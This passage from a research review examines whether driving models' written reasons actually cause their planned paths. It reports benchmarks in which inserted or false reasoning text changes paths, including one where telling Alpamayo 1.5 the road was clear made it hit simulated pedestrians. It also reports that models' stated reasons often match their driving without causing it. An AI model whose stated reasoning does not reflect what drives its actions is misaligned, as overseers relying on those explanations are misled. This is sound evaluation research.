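In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) at Uber tested both Alpamayo models and another driving model, ORION, in the simulator CARLA. Each scene had one important feature, such as a pedestrian or a red light. The researchers compared the models' stated reasons with their driving, then replaced the text of those reasons.

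ORION looked best in the test that only compared text with driving. Its stated intention to speed up, slow down or hold its speed matched what it did in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the scene and distance. Alpamayo 1.5's agreement fell as low as 13% when it approached a stopped car, partly because the Alpamayo models braked early and were already crawling while their text still called for slowing down.

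The ranking reversed when Nguyen and colleagues replaced the text. They took an explanation that ORION had written while braking and inserted it at every step of a drive along an empty road. This shortened the predicted path in 81.9% of steps, by 0.44 meters on average. The same words in random order had almost the same effect (81.4% of steps and 0.43 meters). Repeating the word "depicts" shortened the path by 0.85 meters, nearly twice as much. The text therefore affects ORION's path, but the path does not follow the text's meaning. The high agreement between them probably arose because both responded to the same images.

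Alpamayo 1.5 did follow the meaning of the inserted text. On an empty road, text about a stopped car shortened the predicted two-second path by 0.39 meters, text about a pedestrian shortened it by 0.35, and text about accelerating lengthened it by 0.08. The effect accumulated when the stopped-car text was inserted at every step of a drive, and after 5.9 seconds the car had traveled 20.1 meters less than in the normal run. As a control, Nguyen and colleagues reinserted each model's own text, which changed nothing in any of 24 experiments.

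They then put obstacles in the simulated road and told Alpamayo 1.5 that the road was clear. Without this false text, the car had stopped for every obstacle. With it, the car hit a pedestrian near the curb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four, but always stopped for a car blocking the lane. A path that follows its text will also follow errors in the text, at least when the image gives a weaker signal. These effects are probably larger than they would be on real roads, because NVIDIA trained the model on real recordings and CARLA's unfamiliar images may have given the text more influence than usual.

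Alpamayo-R1 responded in the same way but three to five times more weakly, and Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to reinforcement learning. But they also describe Alpamayo 1.5 as having a stronger VLM and more training data. If so, the comparison doesn't isolate reinforcement learning. Manalu and colleagues, however, say that only the later training differs.

Manalu and colleagues avoided the problem of unfamiliar images by using recordings of real drives. They edited each model's text and measured how far the points on its path moved on average. Since any rewording can shift a path a little, they subtracted the shift caused by a paraphrase. The table gives the remaining shift as a share of the shift caused by blanking the cameras. The fourth model, AutoVLA, generates its path as tokens after its text. ORION's results come from a different set of recordings than the other models'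 results.

| Edit to the text | AutoVLA | ORION | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 26% | 7% | 7% | 0% |
| Replaced with punctuation | 17% | 8% | 1% | 3% |
| Decision from another scene | 4% | 1% | 2% | 14% |
| Decision rewritten to a different one | 10% | −1% | 15% | 19% |
| Decision negated | 1% | 4% | 3% | 18% |

AutoVLA and ORION reacted mostly to whether they had any normal text. Alpamayo 1.5 reacted to all three changes of meaning, while Alpamayo-R1 clearly reacted to only one. Even for Alpamayo 1.5, the largest effect was 0.64 meters, about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. These numbers measure only how far the path shifted, so the evidence that it moves in the direction the text describes comes from CARLA.

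Deleting Alpamayo 1.5's reason changed the path no more than paraphrasing the reason did, but giving it a wrong reason changed the path considerably. Deletion probably has little effect because the images and the car's motion usually lead to the same path as the correct reason. This limits what Song and colleagues' results can show, because removing the reasons might hardly change a model's driving even if false reasons would change it a lot.

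Measuring agreement between text and path again gave a different result. When AutoVLA's text mentioned going left or right, its path ended on that side in 187 of 202 cases on one set of recordings and 66 of 74 on the other. Alpamayo 1.5's path did so in 71 of 155 cases, no better than chance. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, which could determine both its text and its path. Alpamayo's result may understate its agreement, because many of its sideways movements are small nudges within a lane. A car that nudges left on a road that bends right can still end up to the right of where it started. That might also explain how Mayumu and colleagues found perfect agreement for nudges.

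Manalu and colleagues also used an image editor to erase the object that a model had given as its reason. The three models they tested this way stopped mentioning the object, an encouraging sign that their text is grounded in the image, but their paths did not always follow the new text. For example, Alpamayo 1.5 had planned to nudge right around a stopped truck. After they erased the truck, its text described a nudge to the left, but its path hardly changed.

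### Contradictory reasons in a single scene

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the evidence that Alpamayo 1.5 responds to its text. The researchers replaced models' reasoning with texts that called for incompatible maneuvers, and also hid some of the other inputs. Alpamayo 1.5's path stayed the same in every variation. Another model, OpenREAD, kept the same path whenever it had access to the images.

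But they ran this test on only one scene and describe it as an existence proof. The result shows that Alpamayo 1.5 can ignore its text, which agrees with the blocked-lane trials in CARLA, where false text had no effect either. One scene can't outweigh the average effects that Manalu and colleagues measured on 349 driving events.

The main part of the benchmark tests whether a model that understands causes also plans well. Chembu and colleagues wrote 7,285 questions about what affects the car in a scene and what would happen if something changed, such as a light turning red. For 1,000 of these changes, they also constructed a suitable path. They tested ten driving models and three general-purpose VLMs. The best model answered 70.6% of questions correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing. Across models, correct answers had practically no correlation with accurate paths (r = −0.1).

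When a question described a changed scene, most models either overreacted or kept to their original path. Chembu and colleagues report that only WiseAD adjusted its path in proportion to the change. WiseAD was responding to a question it was given, so this result doesn't show that it follows reasons it writes itself. The low correlation across models also doesn't show how text affects the path within any one model.

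### A formal definition of faithfulness

Foutter and colleagues set out what it would take for the path to depend fully on the stated reasons. They first used 200 scenes to compare Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning, and an annotator judged whether each explanation fit the scene. The later version often produced a better path even when its explanation was no better or didn't fit the scene. They concluded that training had improved the driving without reliably improving the reasoning.

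Their own planner writes a scene description z₁, a justification z₂ and a decision z₃ before the path a. In an ideal faithful policy, each step depends only on the one before it:

π(a, z | o) = p(z₁ | o) · p(z₂ | z₁) · p(z₃ | z₂) · p(a | z₃)

The observation o appears only in the first factor, so the image can affect the path only through the text. To test for this, someone overwrites one step with a new value z′, which the notation do(·) marks as a change from outside. A policy is mechanistically faithful if, for every step k and every replacement,

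p(a | do(z_k = z′), o, z₁, …, z_{k−1}) = average of p(a | z₃)

where the average is over the later steps that the policy would generate from z′. If someone replaces "keep lane" with "turn right", the car has to turn right, even if the image had led the policy to keep its lane.

No practical policy could fully meet this standard, since text alone is too coarse to steer by. Foutter and colleagues also consider the interventions impractical to use directly as a training objective. They therefore replace them with five checks on the text and path that a policy produces:

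| Earlier part | Later part | What has to fit |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Scene description | The description is true of the scene |
| Scene description | Justification | The reason follows from the described scene |
| Justification | Decision | The decision follows from the reason |
| Decision | Path | The car does what the decision says |
| Justification | Path | The path also suits the reason |

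The last check is there because a path can fit a decision such as "slow down" without fitting the reason for it. A trace passes only if all five parts fit.

Foutter and colleagues prove that a mechanistically faithful policy always passes the checks if the judge is perfect. The proof assumes that each step follows in meaning from the previous one, which the equation alone doesn't guarantee. A policy that mistook a plastic bag for a child, wrote "child" and braked because of that word would satisfy the equation but fail the first check. Passing the checks is therefore necessary for a policy's text to be both true and a cause of its actions.

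They are not sufficient, because a policy could pass all five while computing its path directly from the image. Its text and path would look the same as if the path had depended on the text.

### Pinocchio: rewarding consistent text

To use the checks in training, Foutter and colleagues built a critic called Pinocchio. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro to label traces as consistent or inconsistent on each check, then trained a 4-billion-parameter VLM to predict those labels. On 100 traces labeled by four people, Gemini's labels matched the majority label in roughly 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the check. Pinocchio's balanced accuracy against Gemini's labels was 87%.

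During reinforcement learning, the planner receives a reward for a path close to the human driver's, a reward for correct formatting, and a penalty from each of Pinocchio's checks. Each check adds log c to the reward, where c is the probability that Pinocchio assigns to "consistent", so the penalty is about 0.11 when c is 0.9 and 2.3 when c is 0.1. If the text calls for yielding and the car speeds up, the penalty comes mainly from the two checks that involve the path, which gives the planner more specific feedback than a single score would.

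The table shows results on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, after training on US scenes. The reward for matching expert reasons comes from a VLM that compares the planner's text with the labeled explanation, much like NVIDIA's reward for reasoning.

| Training | Traces passing all five checks | Path error, relative to second row |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 27.7% | 147% |
| Reward for the path only | 43.4% | 100% |
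| Reward for matching expert reasons | 57.5% | 103% |
| Pinocchio | 61.4% | 104% |

The reported improvements of 4% and 18% are percentage-point differences between Pinocchio and the two rows above it. Pinocchio gained mainly on the two checks that involve the path, while matching expert reasons worked better on the two checks closest to the image. Gemini both labeled the critic's training data and judged these results, so the test favors a planner that has learned what Gemini rates as consistent.

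Foutter and colleagues then used Gemini to add hazards, such as a fire or a falling cyclist, to 66 of the German scenes. The Pinocchio planner responded appropriately in both text and path in 7.6% of cases, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. The reported 1.6-fold improvement is a difference between about five scenes and three, which could easily be due to chance.

The Pinocchio planner's path responded to the hazard in 31.8% of cases, but its text did so in only 18.2%. In at least 13.6% of cases, the path responded to a hazard when the text did not. If Gemini judged these cases correctly, the hazard influenced the path without the text giving an appropriate reason, even though the planner was trained for consistency. Foutter and colleagues did not edit the trained planner's text to test how much the path depended on it.

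### Why the text is easy to bypass in driving

A car's recent motion predicts its next few seconds well. If a car is traveling at 15 meters per second, a model that assumes constant speed will place it 45 meters ahead after three seconds. That prediction is off by only 0.9 meters if the driver speeds up gently, at 0.2 meters per second squared, but by 13.5 meters if the driver brakes at 3 meters per second squared. Most moments resemble the gentle case, so a model can reach a low average error by extending the recent motion, without using its stated reasons or even the images. This could explain why Song and colleagues' model scored well without images.

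NVIDIA's labels partly counter the shortcut because many of them are attached to the moment just before the driver changes speed or direction, when past motion predicts the path poorly. But the reason for the change, such as a red light, is usually also visible in the image, so the model can still brake without relying on its text.

Like driving models, arm policies can bypass their text by acting directly on the image, but many of them can't use past motion as a shortcut. OpenVLA and ECoT receive a single image and no record of past movement, so they can't continue the last motion. The text can also make more difference to an arm's path when several objects are within reach. An arm above a banana and a sponge could reasonably move toward either, while a car on an open road often has only one sensible path. This fits what Trinh and colleagues found about object names in DeepThinkVLA's text.

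The percentages from driving therefore shouldn't be applied to arms, but agreement between text and action could easily mislead observers there too. ORION and AutoVLA usually drove as their text described, although its meaning mostly didn't affect the path, while Alpamayo 1.5 often appeared to contradict text that was influencing it. As with ORION, the text could have little effect on an arm that reliably picks up the object it names. The shortcut through past motion may also become more common in arms, since newer policies such as π0.7 receive several seconds of earlier images.
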